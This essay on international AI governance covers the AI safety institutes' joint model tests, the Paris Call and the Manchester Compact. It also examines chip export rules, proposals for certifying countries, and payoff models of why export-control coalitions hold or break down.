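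The members of the network of AI safety institutes are government technical bodies. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission founded the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they set out to advance the science of AI safety and help governments understand the risks. They planned to do research together, develop common ways to test models and interpret the results, and share tools with countries at every level of development.

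In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members of the network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a tighter focus on the science of testing. Politics probably played a part too, since governments that disagree about regulating AI can still agree on how to measure it. Earlier that year, Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and the Trump administration had renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

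The membership did not change. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members at the time of the renaming.

### The joint tests

The institutes have run three joint tests, mainly to find out how to test models together.

| Date | Leaders | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the scores |
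| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards vary between languages, and so does the reliability of AI graders |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Agents built on open and closed models, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers have to agree on settings and check how an agent reached its result |

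The second test best shows what a varied membership can add. According to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the aim was to find out whether results depend on the language of the test. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades.

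Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The AI grader also made mistakes that only a human reader of the language would have noticed. Kenya has no frontier developer, but its experts can judge an answer in Kiswahili. The two models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how safe current models are in these languages, but the method is still useful.

The third test dealt with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

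Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the result depends on how much time and how many tries they get. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a system each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. An institute that allows one try will report a success rate of 20 percent. An institute that allows five will report

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

for the same agent. If both countries banned the release of agents that succeed more than half the time, only the second would ban this one.

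The United States helped lead the first test but seems to have left the other two to its partners. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the other nine members, but not the United States, as participants in the language test, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine for the agent test. The American institute has the closest access to the leading developers, so its absence limits what the others can learn.

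### What members get and what everyone can read

Institutes in the network help choose the testing methods and learn by running the tests. Their staff also get to know colleagues at other institutes they can call when a model behaves strangely. These contacts are probably the main benefit that outsiders lack, though nobody has measured their value.

Membership in the network does not provide access to unreleased models, as Britain, its coordinator, found with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Companies usually grant that access through separate agreements with individual institutes. The first two joint tests needed no special access because they used publicly downloadable models.

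The institutes publish their reports on the joint tests. They also met in Seoul to continue work on common practice, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links to the resulting document. A Chinese laboratory can use that document as easily as a Canadian laboratory can. This open access gives states less reason to join the club, but it helps if the aim is for everyone to test their models well.

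| Group | Main cost to members | Mainly for members | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process and Friends Group | Officials' time | Meetings and AI courses | The code and companies' reports |
| Global Partnership on AI | Officials' and experts' time | A say in the OECD's AI work | Reports and data |
| Network of institutes | Staff and computing time for tests | Joint tests, contacts and early discussion of methods | Test reports and best practice |

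None of these benefits would persuade a reluctant state to accept a burdensome rule. In the ten-state example, a state needed a reward of 2 to break even on joining a club with a burdensome safety rule. Courses and contacts are unlikely to be worth that much to a government with large AI companies to protect. They may be enough to justify the small amount of work these groups ask for, especially for a government that wants other countries to see it as a serious participant in AI.

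### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of frontier models. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it that day, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

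The declaration stayed open to new signatures. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the signatories but leaves out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the areas where governments urgently need results, while the Canadian text does not.

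Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but the United States did not sign. Neither did Google, Meta or China.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and set up a public collection of tests. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This is one of the more useful promises, because a dangerous model could cause harm inside a company before it is released.

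Other promises are easier to avoid. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Companies that already let outsiders test their models can therefore continue as before, while others can argue that a test would be inappropriate. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little where a country has no such standards. There are no deadlines, common limits on risk, or penalties for signatories that break their commitments.

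The Paris Call so far offers its members little that outsiders don't also get. Its planned collection of tests will be public, so Google can use it without signing. Companies that sign get some good publicity and perhaps a say in the common framework. Google and Meta evidently decided they could bear the criticism they might face for staying out.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants an AI agreement that includes the United States and China. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek one, presenting Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November, he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement.

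*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

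These aims resemble the Paris Call's, but the G20 is a different kind of group. It is the group Naím proposed for trade, and it includes the United States and China, the two states that an agreement on frontier AI most needs. It works by consensus, so either can block or weaken a text. Independent checks will probably be the hardest aim to agree on, because China is likely to resist inspections and the United States has just declined to sign a text with much softer language on outside testing.

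Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise without conditions, and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Unconditional help gives states no reason to accept a rule, but it could enable more of them to test models if they later agree to require testing.

### Measurement first or rules first

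The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth", and the same is true of the Hiroshima code and the network. A government can belong to all three while its companies release whatever they like. Critics also worry that voters may see a summit, a code and a list of signatures and wrongly assume that somebody is checking the models.

The usual reply is that governments need common measurements before they can have common rules. A limit on dangerous abilities means little if two countries can test the same agent, such as the one with a 20 percent chance of success, and get 20 and 67 percent. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* argues that shared ways to understand AI systems are also necessary for trust. Governments are unlikely to accept each other's assurances that a model is safe if they don't trust the tests behind them.

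The history of the nuclear test ban offers some support. From 1976 an international group of seismologists worked out how to detect underground explosions, and ran joint trials of a monitoring network. Diplomats did not negotiate a complete test ban until the 1990s, but much of the technical work was ready when they did. The seismologists did not bring the treaty about, however, since governments agreed to it only after the Cold War had ended. It has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

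Governments may not have twenty years to develop AI rules, and some rules need very little measurement. A government can require a company to report serious accidents, protect staff who raise concerns, or keep a working shutdown switch without first agreeing with nine other countries on how to score a model. But the network's work seems necessary for limits on what a model may be able to do, because those limits depend on agreed measurements.

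The Paris Call is a fair test of the reply because it covers both kinds of rule. If a lack of common measurements were the main obstacle, the signatories should have been vague about limits on dangerous abilities and firm about everything else. They set no limits but promised shutdown mechanisms and confidential channels for whistleblowers, which fits the reply. They were less firm about accidents. They committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but on the details they only recognised the value of stronger arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

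## How states are admitted, and on what terms

Clubs can choose members based on their characteristics or their conduct. A state can't quickly become a democracy or build a chip industry, but it can tighten its export rules or guard its data centres better. Admission tests based on conduct therefore suit a safety club, since they give outsiders a reason to change their behaviour.

### Kinds of entry test

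| Test | What an applicant has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Support for human rights and democracy | The Global Partnership on AI at its founding |
| Capability | Something the members need, such as minerals or factories | Most founding members of Pax Silica |
| Security standards | Protection of chips and models against theft and smuggling | Trusted companies under the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 |
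| Alignment of export controls | Rules that match the members' own | Japan and the Netherlands, which the United States exempted from part of its chip controls in 2024 |
| None | Only that it is a state | WAICO as China proposed it |

Governments combine these tests and relax them for applicants they want. Pax Silica, which has both signatories and guests, admitted Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which would fail most tests of democratic values.

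Of the fifteen AI bodies and agreements that Guey and colleagues coded in June 2026, four are open to every state, four test values, three are regional and one tests capability. They label the other three "club", which is not on their own list of entry rules. They also give each body 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and calculate

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

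The Council of Europe's AI convention scores −1.5, and WAICO's proposed design scores +2. The four bodies that screen members by values average −1.25, while the four open to every state average about +1.1. The bodies that screen are also fairly narrow, scoring 0.25 to 0.5 on a breadth scale from 0 to 1. Guey and colleagues conclude that bodies that screen members by values lean towards rights and safety, while open ones are more willing to stress sovereignty and development.

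This result is partly due to how the index is constructed. Openness is one of its terms, so a body that welcomes every state will tend to score higher for that reason alone. Three terms raise the score and two lower it, so a body stressing all five equally would get +1 instead of 0. Two of the four open cases are WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative that led to it, and without them the average falls to +0.5. Because there are so few cases, and Guey and colleagues chose and scored them themselves, the pattern is a plausible description of these fifteen bodies but weak evidence about others.

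The coding has no category for security standards or export controls, presumably because none of the fifteen supplies chips. Governments set those conditions for admission when they have something more valuable to offer.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the most elaborate entry test so far on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Until then, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, American policy had simply singled out China and a small handful of other countries. The new rule covered the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers, a form of graduated membership in which each tier has its own conditions and benefits.

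Buyers in 18 allied countries could get as many chips as they liked. China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country, from Poland to India and the Emirates, got a quota. BIS set it in units of total processing performance, the same measure it used for its remote-access rule in 2026. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text, gives 790 million units for 2025 to 2027. At 16,000 units for an Nvidia H100, that is

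790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 chips

which the White House (2025) rounded to 50,000. There were four ways to get more.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100 chips | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer outside the lowest tier | About 1,700 a year | A signed statement about use |
| Government agreement | A middle-tier government | 100,000 for the country | Export controls, clean energy and technology security in line with American policy |
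| National trusted company | A company from anywhere outside the lowest tier | About 40,000 per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027 | Security standards, and for middle-tier companies an agreement between the two governments |
| Universal trusted company | A company from the United States or the 18 allies | 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25 percent in all of them | Security standards and advance notice of new sites |

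BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips bought by trusted companies did not count against the host country's quota. The quota therefore in effect limited only untrusted buyers. A country with three national trusted companies could have had about 950,000 chips by 2027 on top of its own quota of 50,000.

To be trusted, a company had to protect its data centres to the highest American standard for unclassified government cloud services, and have an outside auditor confirm this every year. It could not use advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment, and had to report its chip count to BIS twice a year. National companies also had to show how they would prove that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing how fast they responded to nearby servers. No trusted company could train the most advanced models in a middle-tier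 country without permission.

### Why allies objected

The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, among them Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states. Members complained that this divided a single market into tiers, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The Baltic foreign ministers made the same point in their *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. A Polish deputy minister called the measures "a long-term problem" for the country's AI industry, according to Notes from Poland (2025).

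In their *Joint Statement*, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". China Daily (2026) reported that Virkkunen used almost the same words in June 2026, when the American block on Anthropic's models cut off Europe.

The allies left out of the top tier had a good case. The White House said that the 18 favoured countries protected technology well and shared American interests, but it did not explain why Poland, a NATO member, fell short. CEPA, a Washington think tank, proposed working with Poland and the Baltic states to define the security baselines they would have to meet to reach the top tier. Without such baselines, a government could qualify for a bigger quota but could not know how to join the 18, so the rule gave states less clear incentives than it gave companies.

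The US government abandoned the rule before its incentives could be tested. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote on 8 May that the Trump administration intended to replace the rule with something simpler. Four days later, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal took another 18 months.

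### Deals with the Gulf states

Trump was in the Gulf the same week and began bargaining with countries one at a time. In Abu Dhabi the two governments announced an AI campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, prevent smuggling, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

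The Commerce Department did not approve the chips until November 2025, when it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to receive up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Each of these chips is at least twice as fast as an H100, so either company could get more than the Biden rule's default quota for a whole country. But that rule would also have let a national trusted company hold about 99,000 H100s by then, so the deals may have been no more generous than the route they replaced.

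The terms also included financing American data centres, which does nothing to stop smuggling and which few countries could afford. CNAS (2025) supported continued work with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but wanted safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power. Such safeguards would limit partners as well as rivals, and a government might reasonably hesitate to spend billions on those terms.

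Bargaining lets Washington fit the terms to each country. But the governments did not publish the full terms at the time, so other applicants, such as small states, can't tell whether Abu Dhabi got its chips because of its security measures or its money.

In 2026 the Commerce Department added a more standard channel under the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies led by American firms propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Those the department approves get faster licence reviews and priority for federal credit, according to Baker Botts (2026). The department aims to decide within 60 days of a complete application (Federal Register, 2026). Because the sellers apply, a foreign government first has to interest an American company.

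### Certifying countries for safety

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a new International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards with national regulators and then certify countries. It would leave most inspection of companies to their own governments. To be certified, every country, including the United States, would need laws that meet the standards and a regulator able to enforce them.

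One version would require licences for three things:

- training or releasing models that take more than 10²⁴ operations
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

The data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. They would have to account for their chips, guard models against theft, and report customers who train frontier models or use them in risky ways. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to punish violators itself.

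Certified countries would enforce the terms through trade. They would ban any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell such countries chips and models. In the stricter version, a country must write these bans into its own law to be certified. Punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to avoid imposing it. Governments usually have to decide to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave that to others.

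This is a good answer to free-riding, but Trager and colleagues point out that a few departures could bring down the scheme. If a very large market left, others might have to choose between obeying their own bans and trading with it. The scheme would also be hard to start because, as in the ten-state example, the first members would give up trade with most of the world and offer each other little in return.

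The import ban also looks harder to apply than the ban on exporting chips. A customs officer can see a chip, but can't tell by looking at a car whether engineers designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues admit that software is difficult to control. Downloadable models make this harder, because a company anywhere can use one without leaving a commercial record.

Governments are still far from agreeing on the standard itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of these jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models they regulate, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. A certifier could work around some of these differences by judging results instead of the wording of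 laws.

Inspections could expose laboratories' secrets. American inspectors would visit American laboratories and Chinese inspectors would visit Chinese ones, which China might accept more easily than foreign inspection. But the rivals would then have to trust each other's regulators. Aviation has the same problem: a UN agency sets the safety standards, but the American aviation authority still runs its own checks on other countries' regulators.

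### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies, which control most of the chip supply chain, offer access to states that accept three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would keep dangerous systems, and the chips to build them, from non-members.

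Each commitment is meant to support the others. Shared benefits compensate states for the cost of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting members with unsafe systems. A poorer member could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing time, training for its officials and cash. O'Keefe wants poorer states to help design the offer, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

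A central organisation would write the standards and national governments would apply them. The organisation's experts, other members and the intelligence services of powerful states would look for violations. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software.

Chips for Peace differs from certification mainly in what a state gains by joining. Certification protects existing trade, so a poor country with no AI exports has little to gain from it. Chips for Peace offers that country something new. It would also cost the richer members more, and O'Keefe concedes that arms control bodies have often struggled for money.

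O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit only democracies, but thinks that if China learned to make its own advanced chips, its absence would seriously weaken the scheme. No settled way exists to check how a state uses its chips. Governments that develop frontier models may be reluctant to regulate their own projects strictly.

### Lessons from the Financial Action Task Force

Both designs borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 members and admits new ones slowly. Indonesia spent five years as an observer and had to pass a full evaluation before it joined in 2023.

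The task force and its regional partners also judge non-member countries. Evaluators check both a country's laws and how well they work, using 11 outcomes that Trager and colleagues cite as a model. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list". Banks do much of the punishing by checking transactions with listed countries more closely or avoiding them. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average.

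The Financial Action Task Force's grey list gives governments a strong reason to comply. The United Arab Emirates went on the list in March 2022 and came off less than two years later, after tightening enforcement. Having a way off the list matters as much as the penalty for being on it, and the AI Diffusion Rule offered Poland nothing comparable.

The task force is more lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 evaluators found that the United States did not comply with the standard on disclosing who owns companies, but the task force never put it on the grey list. An AI certifier would also be tempted to be lenient, because the countries it most needs to judge would be the hardest to exclude.

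The task force's penalty can hurt a country at any time because the country needs foreign banks every day. A chip embargo lacks this advantage because a country keeps the chips it has already bought.

### One data centre, three routes

Suppose Ardenia, an invented middle-income democracy, wants a 100-megawatt data centre. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the building would hold about 71,000 of them. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 41 days, so other governments would have reason to care who used them.

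Under the Biden rule Ardenia is in the middle tier, and its quota of 50,000 chips is too small for a centre that needs 71,000. Its government could sign an agreement with Washington to double the quota, which would leave 29,000 chips for the rest of the country. Or an Ardenian company could become a national trusted company, whose limit would have passed 71,000 in the third quarter of 2025. An American cloud company could also build the centre if it already had just over a million H100s, because it may place up to 7 percent of its chips in a middle-tier country. Ardenia knows these limits in advance, but if chips became twice as efficient, the same building would hold the equivalent of 142,000 and exceed even the doubled quota.

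A bilateral deal has no fixed number. Ardenia asks an American company to propose a package and then negotiates. It has no sovereign wealth fund, so it might offer minerals, a promise to buy American equipment, or tighter export controls. Under the November 2026 rule, the supplier would need a licence if it knew the centre would rent the equivalent of 750 H100s or more to Chinese companies. That is about 1 percent of the centre's capacity. Ardenia might get its chips quickly or wait behind richer applicants, and a new administration could change the terms.

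To be certified, Ardenia passes a licensing law and, because it has few experts, asks the international organisation to monitor its data centre. A training run there would cross the threshold of 10²⁴ operations within ten hours, so the developers would need licences too. Certification would not guarantee chips, because Trager and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for exports. Ardenia may also have to ban AI products from uncertified countries. If China were one of them and Ardenia's largest trading partner, the ban could cost Ardenia more than the data centre is worth. Under Chips for Peace, Ardenia could instead use computing time reserved for it in another member's data centre, without building its own.

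### After the chips arrive

All of these routes give the supplier most of its power before delivery. Suppose Ardenia receives its chips in five batches, each worth 20 to it over the batch's lifetime. Once a batch is running, Ardenia could earn another 10 from it by breaking the terms and renting to banned customers. If it does, it keeps the batches it has but receives no more.

| Batches delivered | Value still to come | Gain from breaking the terms |
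|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 |

Ardenia keeps its word until the fourth of five batches arrives. If all five had come at once, it would have had no material reason to keep it. Delivering in batches gives Ardenia a reason to comply, but only until the order is nearly complete.

The Biden rule dealt with this partly by limiting the possible loss. An American cloud company could put no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one middle-tier country, and trusted companies needed plans to stop anyone from seizing their chips. BIS could revoke a company's status, which would end new shipments but leave the installed chips in place. An American operator is a better safeguard, at least while the host government lets it run the site.

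O'Keefe sees the same danger in sharing benefits, since a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights. Remote access would avoid that risk, but the American block of June 2026 gave recipients good reason to prefer chips. Belfield suggests tracking chips with unique identities, a record of each transfer and random audits. These measures would reveal a violation but not reverse it. Hardware that blocks forbidden uses might prevent one, although O'Keefe calls such mechanisms speculative and questions how well they would withstand a capable government.

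The supplier can still withhold replacements and the next generation of chips. That threat is serious for a country that wants to stay near the frontier, but weak for one that only wants an ability that frontier systems have already surpassed. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that the cost of reproducing an ability falls after its first demonstration, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring. If the computing power needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, Ardenia's 71,000 chips could do after three years what would have taken 1.9 million chips when they arrived.

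## What pulls members apart

Suppliers have their own reasons to break an agreement. As the example of the American and Japanese toolmakers showed, each country bears the full loss of its own sales but shares the security benefit with its partners. If it breaks the agreement and sells, it can also win its partners' customers.

### A payoff table for two toolmakers

After an eleven-month investigation, the US House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that China spent $38 billion with the five largest makers of chipmaking tools in 2024. That was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022. TrendForce puts China's share of sales at 44 percent for Tokyo Electron, 42 percent for Lam Research, 41 percent for KLA, and 36 percent each for ASML and Applied Materials.

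No other company could fill ASML's orders for its best machines, but America's Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron compete in tools for etching, deposition and cleaning. The two are of similar size, so suppose each has total sales of 100, with China accounting for 42 of Lam's and 44 of Tokyo Electron's. Suppose also that each government values keeping the tools out of China at 60, which requires both companies to stop selling there. If only one stops, the other takes over all of its Chinese orders.

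| | Japan sells | Japan refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States sells** | US 42, Japan 44 | US 86, Japan 0 |
| **United States refuses** | US 0, Japan 86 | US 60, Japan 60 |

As before, both governments do better if both refuse than if both sell, but each gains by selling no matter what the other does. By selling, Japan gets 86 instead of 60 if the United States refuses, and 44 instead of nothing if the United States sells too. Each would refuse unprompted only if it valued the denial at 86 or more and trusted the other to refuse too.

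The table counts sales, but a country that gives up a sale loses less than its full value, because the company also saves the cost of making the machine. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows an operating profit of about 35 percent of sales. If the governments counted only profit at that margin, selling while the other refused would bring in 30 instead of 86. Each would then refuse as long as it expected the other to refuse, and the problem would be mostly one of trust. For a government that also counts jobs and research budgets, the figure would be somewhere between 30 and 86.

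There is some evidence that companies take over each other's customers. The Select Committee found that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers greatly increased their revenue from Chinese companies on American restriction lists as the United States tightened the rules for its own toolmakers. Part of that increase would have happened anyway, because China was buying more from everyone, and early figures for 2025 show a slight fall. The committee also wants tighter controls on allies. But general growth doesn't explain the large gap the committee found between American and foreign sales to companies already on the lists.

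American companies also looked for ways to keep selling. The committee thinks Lam may have moved sales from listed Chinese companies to newer replacements that Washington had not yet listed.

### Lost sales during a boom

China's share of ASML's sales fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026). ASML expects China's share to be 20 percent for the whole year. On the total sales of €36 billion to €40 billion that ASML forecast in April, China would buy €7 billion to €8 billion, down from about €10 billion in 2024. ASML's sales elsewhere are growing by far more than that decline. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and more demand for machines than ASML can meet.

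Japanese companies have had a similar year. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) reports that the combined sales to China of Japan's top five chip toolmakers fell for the first time, to ¥1.47 trillion. Yet in October Tokyo Electron forecast an 87 percent rise in operating profit, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026).

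Export controls caused only part of these losses. Chinese factories had stocked up on machines in earlier years, and Beijing now requires chipmakers to buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. That requirement also weakens the temptation to defect, since a government that lifted its controls would win back fewer customers with each passing year.

Peter Wennink, a former chief executive of ASML, predicted that losing China would make little difference in the long run because "the fabs would be built somewhere else". The boom has so far proved him right. It also means that the coalition has not yet faced a slump, when toolmakers would have idle factories and no other buyers.

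Allies can also compare their losses with those of American companies. According to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026), Lam still got 35 percent of its revenue from China in the quarter to September 2026, well above the 20 percent ASML expects. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up more.

### South Korean factories in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. According to Fortune (2025), these plants account for a sizable share of the two companies' production. The plants need American tools, and from 2023 an indefinite permission let the companies bring in most of these tools without a licence.

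On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of that permission, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called a Biden-era loophole. Officials expected the change to require another 1,000 licences a year. After talks with South Korea, they settled on a single annual review, in which each company lists in advance the tools it will need. Samsung and SK Hynix both got approval for 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) reports that they must apply again every year from 2027.

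South Korea is therefore vulnerable to both China and the United States. China could shut or harass the plants if Seoul joined stricter controls, and the United States could let them decay by refusing to renew their yearly licence. The coalition can hardly do without South Korea's memory chips. Yearly renewal gives Washington a regular chance to ask for concessions, but it also makes American permission a poor basis for planning a factory meant to run for decades. Over time both companies may invest elsewhere, which would reduce China's hold over them.

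### The Nexperia dispute

China's retaliation against the Netherlands in 2025 hit the car industry. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in each vehicle. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which covered Nexperia because Wingtech was on the list. The next day, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology out of Europe. The government denied acting under American pressure, but court documents showed that American officials had told it the chief executive would probably have to be replaced if Nexperia wanted an exemption.

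Beijing responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packages most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. In late October, after talks between Xi and Trump, Beijing agreed to let exports resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). In November Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, and the Dutch suspended their order.

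The Netherlands took the risk, but the United States and China negotiated a way out, which is discouraging for any small member thinking of acting first. Retaliation made the Dutch back down in this dispute, which was about who controlled a company. But they did not loosen their export controls on ASML's machines to end it, and they stayed in the coalition.

### Tariffs from the lead state

The United States has also threatened its partners over matters unrelated to China. In August 2025 Trump warned countries with taxes on digital services that he would raise tariffs on them and restrict their access to American chips. In January 2026 he threatened the Netherlands and seven other European countries with a 10 percent tariff in a quarrel over Greenland, but dropped the threat four days later. Such uncertainty can reduce toolmakers' sales. ASML reports that in 2025 some customers hesitated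 to invest in factories because tariffs might make the equipment much more expensive, though it does not say whose tariffs.

Such threats also weaken the ones meant to hold the coalition together. In the payoff table, Japan gains 26 by selling while the United States refuses. Suppose that an American tariff would cost Japan 40, and that Japan expects it with a probability of 90 percent if it sells and 10 percent if it refuses. Selling then adds an expected cost of

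(0.9 − 0.1) × 40 = 32

which is more than 26, so Japan refuses to sell. If the United States also imposes tariffs on loyal partners 40 percent of the time, over other disputes, the added cost of selling falls to (0.9 − 0.4) × 40 = 20, and Japan sells.

### The American decision to sell the H200

The United States itself has made the most important departure from the chip controls so far. In December 2025, during trade talks with China, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The chip was two years old but still more powerful than any chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China.

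The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January. To collect its share, the government charged a 25 percent import tariff on the chips, which Nvidia had to bring from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. The government probably used an import tariff because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for the controls, pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

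The United States approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, or a million in all. China let in very few of them. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

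AsiaOne reports that by November about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten buyers had received that many, only a tenth of the chips Washington had licensed would have reached the mainland.

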